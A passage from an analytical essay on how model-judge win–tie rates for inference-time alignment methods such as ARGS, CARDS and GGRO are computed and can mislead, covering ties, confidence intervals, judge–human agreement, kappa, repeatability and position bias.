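The abstract quotes only the result against greedy decoding, which is the highest of the four figures. That choice is defensible because ARGS-greedy also picks the highest-scoring token each time, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. But greedy decoding often gets stuck repeating itself, which makes it fairly easy to beat, and ARGS does much less well against the two sampling methods.

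The GPT-4 results agree only in part with the automatic scores, though Khanov and colleagues call them consistent. By average reward, ARGS has its largest lead over nucleus sampling and its smallest over greedy decoding. In the GPT-4 comparisons, greedy decoding is furthest behind ARGS and nucleus sampling is close to level. Under the reward model, a lead of 1.76 points between two answers would mean an 85% chance that a person prefers the better one. A win–tie rate of 55.33% is much lower and suggests that much of the reward lead over sampling reflects preferences specific to the reward model, which ARGS optimises for.

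A win–tie rate also depends on the baseline. ARGS had a rate of 72.33% against PPO on Reddit-style questions, but this doesn't show that ARGS works better there than on HH-RLHF, because the opponent, the language model and the prompts all changed, and the PPO run used default settings. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new penalty for drifting too far from the original model and compares it with a model trained using the standard penalty. A modest win rate against such a baseline could be more impressive than a high one against greedy decoding.

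### How ties raise the figure

Let w, t and l be the shares of wins, ties and losses, which add up to 1. If two methods are equally good in the judge's view, wins and losses are equal, so each is (1 − t)/2. The win–tie rate is then

w + t = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

In an even contest, each method has a win–tie rate of 50% if there are no ties, 55% if 10% of comparisons are ties, and 65% if 30% are. When there are ties, either method could therefore be described as having "won or tied" most comparisons against the other.

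For a given win–tie rate R, wins outnumber losses only if ties make up less than 2R − 1 of the comparisons. For ARGS, this limit is 28.7% against greedy decoding, 24.0% against contrastive search, 10.7% against nucleus sampling and 8.7% against top-k sampling. If GPT-4 had rated 30 of the 300 pairs as ties, ARGS would have 136 wins and 134 losses against nucleus sampling. With the same number of ties against top-k sampling, it would have 133 wins and 137 losses, despite a published win–tie rate above 54%.

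The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' headline result, a win–tie rate above 66% against each kind of baseline, averaged over six tests. Their method lost about a third of its comparisons. It could have won the other two-thirds, or it could have won a third and tied a third, which would make wins and losses equal. At their lowest rate, 59.3%, wins and losses would be equal if about 19% of the comparisons were ties.

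A win–tie rate below 50% is easier to interpret because it means the method lost more than half of its comparisons, however many of the others were ties. Wang and colleagues found that heavily steered ARGS fell below 40%, which means it lost more than 60% of its comparisons.

There are two common alternatives. One gives half a point for each tie, w + t/2, and the other leaves ties out, w/(w + l). Both give 50% for an even contest. (The plain win rate, w, errs in the opposite direction, giving 45% for an even contest with 10% ties.)

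Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, report wins, ties and losses separately, so the formulas can be compared. Their method, GGRO, waits until the language model is unsure of the next token, then uses the reward model to choose a token that should raise the answer's reward. They tested it on 150 HH-RLHF prompts with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, using the ARGS prompt with Li and colleagues' additions. Best-of-64 is best-of-N with 64 answers, and rejection sampling generates answers until one passes a test based on its reward. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares.

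| GGRO against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win–tie rate | Ties as half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model (8B) | 57.3% | 12.7% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| ARGS (8B) | 52.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Rejection sampling (8B) | 45.3% | 14.0% | 40.7% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Best-of-64 (8B) | 45.3% | 10.0% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-64 (3B) | 46.7% | 18.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% |

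Against best-of-64 on the larger model, GGRO won 68 comparisons and lost 67. Its win–tie rate was 55.3%, a point higher than the ARGS result against top-k sampling. The same judgements give best-of-64 a win–tie rate of 54.7%. Lin and Zhang write that GGRO consistently achieves high win rates against strong baselines, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of one prompt.

The two alternatives give similar results here, but they diverge when most comparisons are ties. With 5 wins, 94 ties and 1 loss over 100 prompts, the win–tie rate is 99%, the rate with ties counted as half is 52%, and the rate without ties is 83%. Counting ties as half best reflects what a user would notice, which is very little. Leaving ties out shows which side the judge favored when it didn't declare a tie, but that rate is based on only six prompts.

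Li and colleagues report a 99% win–tie rate for CARDS against an unsteered LLaMA-7B, judged by GPT-4. That figure alone shows only that the unsteered model almost never won. It's unlikely that nearly all the other results were ties, because in separate ratings GPT-4 gave CARDS an average of 6.28 and the unsteered model 5.26. Papers would do best to print the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so that readers can calculate every version of the rate.

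### How much can 300 prompts show?

A different draw of 300 prompts would have given somewhat different results. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n prompts is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the ARGS result against top-k sampling, p is 0.5433 and n is 300. The square root is 0.0288, so the margin is 5.6 points.

| Baseline | Win–tie rate | 95% interval | Tie share that would make the contest even |
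|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64.33% | 58.9% to 69.8% | 28.7% |
| Contrastive search | 62.00% | 56.5% to 67.5% | 24.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 55.33% | 49.7% to 61.0% | 10.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 54.33% | 48.7% to 60.0% | 8.7% |

The intervals for nucleus and top-k sampling include 50%, so these results wouldn't show that ARGS is better even if there had been no ties. Ties count toward the win–tie rate, so when there are ties, two equally good methods would each score above 50%. Reporting such rates to two decimal places makes little sense when the margin of error is more than five percentage points.

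If the counts are available, a simpler check deals with ties properly. When two methods are equally good, each comparison that isn't a tie is like a coin toss. In 95% of experiments, the difference between wins and losses will be smaller than about twice the square root of the number of such comparisons. In Lin and Zhang's tests, between 122 and 135 of the 150 comparisons weren't ties, so GGRO needed a lead of about 22 or 23 wins to exceed that limit.

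It led the unsteered model by 41, which is a clear result, and ARGS by 24, which only just passes. Its lead over rejection sampling was 7. Chance could explain even its lead of 18 over best-of-64 on the smaller model, despite a win–tie rate of 65.3%.

By the same check, ARGS's lead over greedy decoding would remain statistically clear with up to about 18% ties, and its lead over contrastive search with up to about 13%. Tie rates that high are plausible, so even these two better results are less secure than they look.

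Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. A margin of three points around 50% needs about 1,070 prompts, and a margin of two points about 2,400. Wang and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 test prompts for their automatic scores but sent the answers to only 300 of them to GPT-4. With all 1,000, the margin would have been about three points.

These intervals cover only the random variation from the choice of prompts. They leave out any variation in the judge's scores between runs, and any systematic error in its judgements, which more prompts would not reduce.

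### Why judges give so many ties

Judges use only a few of the ten possible scores. In Lin and Zhang's separate ratings of single answers from the 8B model, Gemini's scores averaged 8.03 for the unsteered model and 8.75 for GGRO. Five of the other six methods, including ARGS and best-of-64, fall in between. When most answers score an 8 or a 9, many pairs will have the same score.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each prompt had one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Every judge rated each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, but two of the strongest judges also gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. Girrbach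 and colleagues explain that most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

One reported figure is how often the preferred answer scored strictly higher, and the other is how often it scored at least as high. The difference between them is the share of ties. The table gives the results for three of the judges.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
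|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for all 12 judges, but some of the extra decisions were wrong. Llama3 70B's share of ties fell by about 15 percentage points, and about 11 of those points went to the answer GPT-4 had preferred. InternLM's share fell by 35 points, which split almost evenly between the two answers, as random choices would. A low tie rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge can tell answers apart.

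Across the 12 judges, ties made up between 23% and 48% of pairs on the ten-point scale, so two equally good methods would each have a win–tie rate between 61% and 74%. The ARGS procedure should produce fewer ties because GPT-4 sees both answers at once, which Girrbach and colleagues note can reduce the problem. In the five GGRO comparisons above, where Gemini also saw both answers, ties ranged from 10% to 19%. That range is only a rough guide to the missing ARGS tie rate, since GPT-4 may have behaved differently in 2023, but it makes the comparisons with nucleus and top-k sampling look about even.

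Scores also change when a judge rates the same answer again. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each answer with random sampling switched on. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. When most scores lie within a point or two of one another, small changes can turn a tie into a win or a loss.

For example, a judge might give answer A an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1, and answer B an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. If the two scores are drawn independently, B wins 36% of the time, A wins 6%, and they tie 58%. Answer A then has a win–tie rate of 64%, about the same as the ARGS headline figure, even though its average score from the judge is lower than B's.

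Girrbach and colleagues address this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, as G-Eval does. In the example, this gives 8.1 for A and 8.4 for B. A related method uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. Across eight or more sets of paired answers, both methods matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores for most judges, with gains in average accuracy of up to five points.

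The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it works poorly with some judges. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge text, failed because it didn't follow the new prompts. Exact ties also become very rare, so a lead of 0.01 counts as a win unless the researcher decides in advance which differences are small enough to count as ties.

### Which GPT-4?

Papers that copy the ARGS evaluation don't all use the same judge, and some don't identify it precisely.

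| Paper | Judge | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | "GPT-4" | Win–tie rate |
| Li and colleagues | "GPT-4" and "Claude-3" | Win–tie rate and average score |
| *Collab* | "GPT-4" | Win–tie rate |
| Wang and colleagues | "GPT-4" | Win–tie rate |
| Lin and Zhang | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Wins, ties, losses and average score |
| *DNAlign* | A version of DeepSeek-R1 | Average score |

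A paper that says only "GPT-4" doesn't identify which model produced its scores, because the name covers a series of models. OpenAI released versions under names such as gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, where the digits after "gpt-4" give the version's date. Some general names stand for one of these dated versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists gpt-4-turbo-preview as one such name.

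The choice of judge can change a win–tie rate by several percentage points. Li and colleagues had both GPT-4 and Claude-3 compare CARDS with other methods. On Mistral-7B, CARDS had a win–tie rate of 86% against PPO with GPT-4 as judge and 79% with Claude-3. On LLaMA-7B, its rate against DPO was 79% with GPT-4 and 83% with Claude-3. Neither judge consistently gave CARDS higher rates, so a fixed correction can't make papers that used different judges comparable.

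Researchers may no longer be able to run the original judges. OpenAI classes a model as "Shutdown" when the model stops accepting requests through the company's standard programming interface. A developer replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* reported that gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview had already been shut down on 26 March 2026. An independent list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 23 October 2026 as the date for gpt-4, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo and the first version of GPT-4o. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, none of these models has been available through the standard interface since then. Later models may soon be shut down too, as a thread on OpenAI's forum from 30 October gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

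Without the original judge, nobody can check the 64.33% by running the same test again. But a researcher could generate the answers again and give them to a current judge. Khanov and colleagues released their code, and Li and colleagues used public copies of the fine-tuned LLaMA model and its reward model.

The result would be a new measurement, though, and a difference from 64.33% would be hard to interpret, because the new judge might have different preferences or just give more or fewer ties. If two methods are equally good, a rise in the tie share from 10% to 20% lifts the win–tie rate from 55% to 60%, even though neither method wins more often than the other. For the same reason, a new method's rate from a 2026 judge shouldn't go in a table beside the ARGS figures from 2023. The new judge would have to score the old methods as well.

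If researchers publish the answers and both scores for every pair, others can recount the ties even after the judge is no longer available. Researchers can also use a judge with public parameters, like most of those in Girrbach and colleagues' study, and keep a copy. An open judge may be less accurate than the best commercial one, but no company can withdraw a copy the researcher already has.

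## How closely do model judges agree with people?

Khanov and colleagues rely on a well-known result when they use GPT-4 as a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That figure excludes ties, and it doesn't guarantee that GPT-4 and a group of people would produce the same win rate.

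### The MT-Bench experiment

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Participants could choose the better answer or declare a tie, but were instructed on the voting page to use ties sparingly.

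GPT-4 compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person or two different people, give the same verdict on a random question. The table shows the results for the opening questions.

| Comparisons | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
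|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The 85% agreement rate covers only the comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, about 64% of the total. In the published counts, they picked the same winner in about 54 of every 100 comparisons and opposite winners in 10. Both declared a tie in 12, and in the other 24 only one of them did.

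GPT-4 therefore rarely contradicted a person outright. But disagreements about ties affect a win–tie rate, which counts every tie in the tested method's favour. The ARGS procedure also shows GPT-4 each pair only once, so a verdict that would change if the responses were swapped still counts as a win or a loss. MT-Bench would count that verdict as a tie and exclude it from the 85% agreement figure.

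Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the models are. It rose from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The main test of ARGS compares it with other ways of decoding the same LLaMA model, so 70% is probably the better guide, at least for the close comparisons with nucleus and top-k sampling.

The result extends beyond graduate students. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and compare two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with those voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

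### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge than a person, because a judge that always sides with the majority will usually agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another.

The highest agreement with people that a judge could reach on MT-Bench is somewhere between 81% and about 90%, depending on how people's disagreements are spread over the questions. If 90% of people prefer the same answer on every question, two people agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), close to what Zheng and colleagues found, and a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with 90% of people. If people are instead unanimous on 62% of questions and evenly split on the rest, two people agree 81% of the time, and so do that judge and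 a person. GPT-4 may be close to the limit or several points below it.

Zheng and colleagues put the limit at 90%, which is how often people agreed with the majority of voters. But that majority appears to include each person's own vote, which would inflate the figure.

People also saw GPT-4's explanation whenever its verdict differed from theirs. They called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained points that people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

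### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two judges who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. With two equally common verdicts it is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, which means the agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

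Agreement of 80% can be no better than chance when one method wins most comparisons. If a judge and a person each prefer the new method 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. A paper that checks its judge on comparisons where one method nearly always wins can therefore report high agreement even if the judge can't identify the exceptions.

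In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated kappa for 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench records people's preferences, JudgeBench labels the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, without ties | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
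|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, kappa is between 34 and 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Most of this gap seems to come from ties, because the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

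By the same rough conversion, GPT-4's kappa in 2023 was 0.49 and the kappa between two people was 0.44. The best judges of early 2026 therefore agree with people hardly more than GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, even though they are much better than older models at recognising correct answers. A likely reason is that people disagree with each other too much on MT-Bench for a better judge to stand out. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' written reasoning, so these judges might do better in normal use.

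A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A researcher who chose it because it agrees with people's preferences would have a poor judge of whether a difficult answer is right.

### From agreement to a win rate

Agreement and kappa don't show which method benefits from the judge's errors. Suppose people prefer each of two methods half the time, and a judge agrees with them on 85% of comparisons. Each method's win rate under the judge is still 50% if the errors favour both equally often, but one method's win rate rises to 65% if all the errors favour it.

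That is the worst case, but it is slightly higher than the 64.33% that ARGS scored against greedy decoding, so 85% agreement is not enough to show that people would prefer ARGS. To show that, a researcher would need to know how the judge errs on these particular answers.

### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

Like scores for single answers, verdicts on pairs can change when a judge repeats the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate for a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one:

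flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of trials)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Verdicts on most pairs were stable, but each judge had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

These figures probably overstate how random judges are in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores above 9 out of 10 on both sides. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, which may have caused some of the flips. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates randomness from order effects for four small open models. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing the order changed between 19 and 47.

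Larger commercial models can vary even when nothing in the prompt changes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each in a fixed order, with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 6.4% of the pairs. The same model won overall in every run.

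Random flips don't usually create a false winner. If a judge's most common verdict favours a method on 64% of prompts, and each verdict has a 13.6% chance of flipping, the expected win rate is 60%. The noise shrinks the lead, and averaging repeated verdicts would restore it. Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 11 trials matches the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average.

Repeating a comparison shows only which verdict a judge usually gives, and another judge may usually give a different one. Yagubyan's two judges gave the same majority verdict on 76% of pairs (kappa 0.51). Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

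A judge can be repeatable without being reliable, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found a clear example in Qwen 3 8B. It had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges they tested for this on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But it had the third-lowest kappa of all 21 judges on JudgeBench, and it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places.

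### Do overall verdicts follow the rubric?

A judge's verdict might be repeatable but have little to do with the qualities it is supposed to assess. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas to predict the overall verdict from the five scores.

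The five scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with written reasoning and about 90% without it.

Feuer and colleagues warn that rankings based on such verdicts can be largely noise, but unexplained variation isn't necessarily random. Their prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject, which a formula with the same weights for every question can't capture. A judge might also respond consistently to some quality outside the rubric. The test included no human verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people's overall preferences would fit their own ratings any better.

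The results show that a stable ranking is weak evidence of a good judge. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into one strength score per model, much as a Bradley–Terry model does, and the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those scores. Averaging over hundreds of questions can produce a stable ranking even if the rubric explains few of the individual verdicts.

### Two studies of short stories

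Fiction has no correct answers to check a judge against, and the results of two studies from late 2026 seem to conflict on how well model judges evaluate it. In one, a model judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. In the other, the judge preferred one group of models in nearly every pair, while readers were divided.

The favourable result comes from Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, who used Gemma-3-12B as a judge to check whether their training method made stories more varied. On 100 stories that people also labelled, the judge's labels matched theirs 89.9% of the time, while people's labels matched each other 91.6% of the time. The table shows most of the labels.

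| Label | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Coherence | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Follows the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |

None of these labels records which story is better. It is much easier to agree on whether a story has an ending, or whether it is horror or romance, than on whether it is moving. The judge also had an advantage because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared its labels with people's combined label, not with each person's.

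Some of the percentages would look less impressive after a correction for chance. For most models in the study, Gemma rated more than 99% of the stories as coherent. If people's labels were similarly one-sided, a judge that called every story coherent would match them at least as often as Gemma did. The genre result is more informative because there were nine genres to choose from.

The same paper has better evidence that people and the judge agree when quality differs a lot. Three people rated sets of stories from three training methods on a five-point scale. Two methods averaged 4.02 and 4.01 for quality, and the third averaged 1.79. The judge-based quality scores showed the same pattern, at 0.990, 0.983 and 0.534.

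*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) sets a harder test. It compares stories from "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with stories from models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories and had to choose one from each pair. The two stories in each pair were written from the same premise.

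The model judge combined Llama and Qwen models. It rated each story separately, on a scale of 1 to 5, for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The story in each pair with the higher average counted as the judge's preference.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning length, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
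| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Chance could explain the readers' preference in each of the three comparisons, but the judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs.

This judge had passed a validation test on an older set of 97 stories, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings. That set mixed human stories with the output of much weaker models, so the differences in quality were larger and people agreed about them more. The judge's good performance on that set didn't carry over to stories that were similar in quality.

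The readers hardly agreed with each other either. Two of them chose the same story 51.9% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Each reader tended to choose consistently, so they don't seem to have been careless. One preferred the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, and readers gave different weight to qualities such as engagement and authenticity. No judge could therefore have agreed closely with all of them, but one that reflected their overall views would have preferred the reasoning model in close to half of the pairs.

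### How a 60% preference becomes a 100% win rate

A judge can exaggerate a preference without making what would normally count as a mistake. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B for every prompt, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice will pick A every time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Readers' votes for A | 60% |
| The judge's win rate for A | 100% |
| Agreement between two readers | 52% |
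| Agreement between the judge and a reader | 60% |
| Agreement between the judge and the majority | 100% |
| Kappa between the judge and a reader | 0 |

Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B in every pair, and a judge always picks A. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, the highest rate any judge could reach, while two readers agree with each other only 52% of the time. GPT-4 looked good on MT-Bench by the same comparison, and this judge would score better than a human reader. But it gives A a 100% win rate even though 40% of readers prefer B. Of these measures, only kappa shows a problem. It corrects for the agreement a judge would get by always picking A without reading the stories, so this judge's kappa is zero.

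This can even reverse the result. Suppose 55% of readers prefer A on 60 of 100 prompts, but only 10% prefer it on the other 40. Because the majority-predicting judge counts narrow and overwhelming majorities equally, it gives A a 60% win rate, although 63% of all votes go to B.

Some of the judge's preference for GPT-5 could come from this effect, but it can't fully explain the DeepSeek result. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1 60 of their 140 votes. A majority requires four of the seven readers, so R1 could have won a majority in at most 15 of the 20 pairs. The judge chose it in 19, and agreed with people about the better story in only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs. The judge was responding to something in the stories that most of these readers didn't value, not just turning a slight preference into a unanimous one.

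## What besides quality changes a model judge's verdict?

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, how long the answers are, who wrote them and how they look. A method can therefore gain or lose several points of win rate without its answers getting better or worse.

To find such biases, researchers change one feature of a comparison, keep the rest the same and check whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a benchmark called CALM that covers 12 biases, mostly in this way. Some verdicts would change anyway, because judges don't always repeat themselves, so CALM also sends each judge the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's tests on judges from 2024 and 2026 and used the repeats as a control:

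excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a plain repeat

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but it also changed 9% when given the same prompt again. The 6-point difference is evidence of position bias.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual check is the swap test, in which the judge compares each pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its two verdicts contradict each other.

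Position bias was large in early judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. The preference reversed in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. Random choices would reverse in 50% of cases, so the GPT-3.5 figure could mostly reflect random choice, but Llama 2 must have strongly preferred one position.

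Judges' preference for an answer in a particular position may come partly from how language models process text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites research in which attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, gave extra weight to the start of a text. That can't be the whole explanation, because some judges favour the second answer.

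Newer judges do much better on CALM's position test of 439 pairs. The excess was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the bias has almost disappeared from current language models. It remains in the cheaper "typed decision models" they also tested, which return a probability for each option without writing text. These had an excess of 8 to 24 points, although every prompt told them to ignore the order.

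*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports less reassuring results. Four judges chose between pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The reversal rate alone doesn't separate position bias from chance, and random choices would produce a rate close to DeepSeek-V3.1's. Either way, about half of that judge's verdicts depended on something other than the summaries.

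The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Two summaries of the same article are often hard to rank, while each CALM pair has a preferred answer and a rejected one.

Position bias doesn't always favor the same position, even for one judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second, by 273 to 27. But when Yagubyan tested GPT-4o-mini on 29 pairs of answers, the first answer won most of the trials on 21 of them. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on another.

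Some measures can also miss position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win share of the answer shown first was from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small, cheap models generally did worst. But if a judge picked the answer shown first in both orders on 20% of pairs, and the answer shown second in both orders on another 20%, the first position's win share would still be 50%, although the order decided 40% of the pairs.

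Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, but the test was easy to pass because the two answers in each pair were identical and the judge could declare a tie.

### Random order turns the bias into noise

Suppose a share b of verdicts follow position alone, and the tested method would win a share w of comparisons under an unbiased judge. If the order is random, the method wins half of the position-driven verdicts, so its measured win rate is

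(1 − b) × w + b × 0.5 = 0.5 + (1 − b) × (w − 0.5)

If the true win rate is 70% and b is 0.3, this gives 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 64%. The table compares the possible designs for a judge that favours the first answer and never declares a tie by itself.

| Design | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Tested answer always first | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Tested answer always second | 49% | 0% | 51% |
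| Random order | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Both orders, contradictions count as ties | 49% | 30% | 21% |

Showing the responses in a fixed order can make a clearly better method look even with its baseline. Randomizing the order pulls every win rate toward 50% but doesn't change which method is ahead, except by chance. On 300 prompts, the order would decide 90 verdicts, so a different random draw could easily move the win rate by up to three points.

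Judging both orders removes that variation and exposes the contradictions, but it takes twice as many judgments. The result then depends on how the paper counts the ties. Counting them as half a win gives 64% again, leaving them out gives 70%, and counting them as wins (the win–tie rate) gives 79%, the same as if the tested answer had always come first.

Leaving out the ties recovers the true rate only if the contradictory pairs are like the others, but they are more likely to be the close ones. If the two methods are really even on those pairs, 64% is the correct figure.

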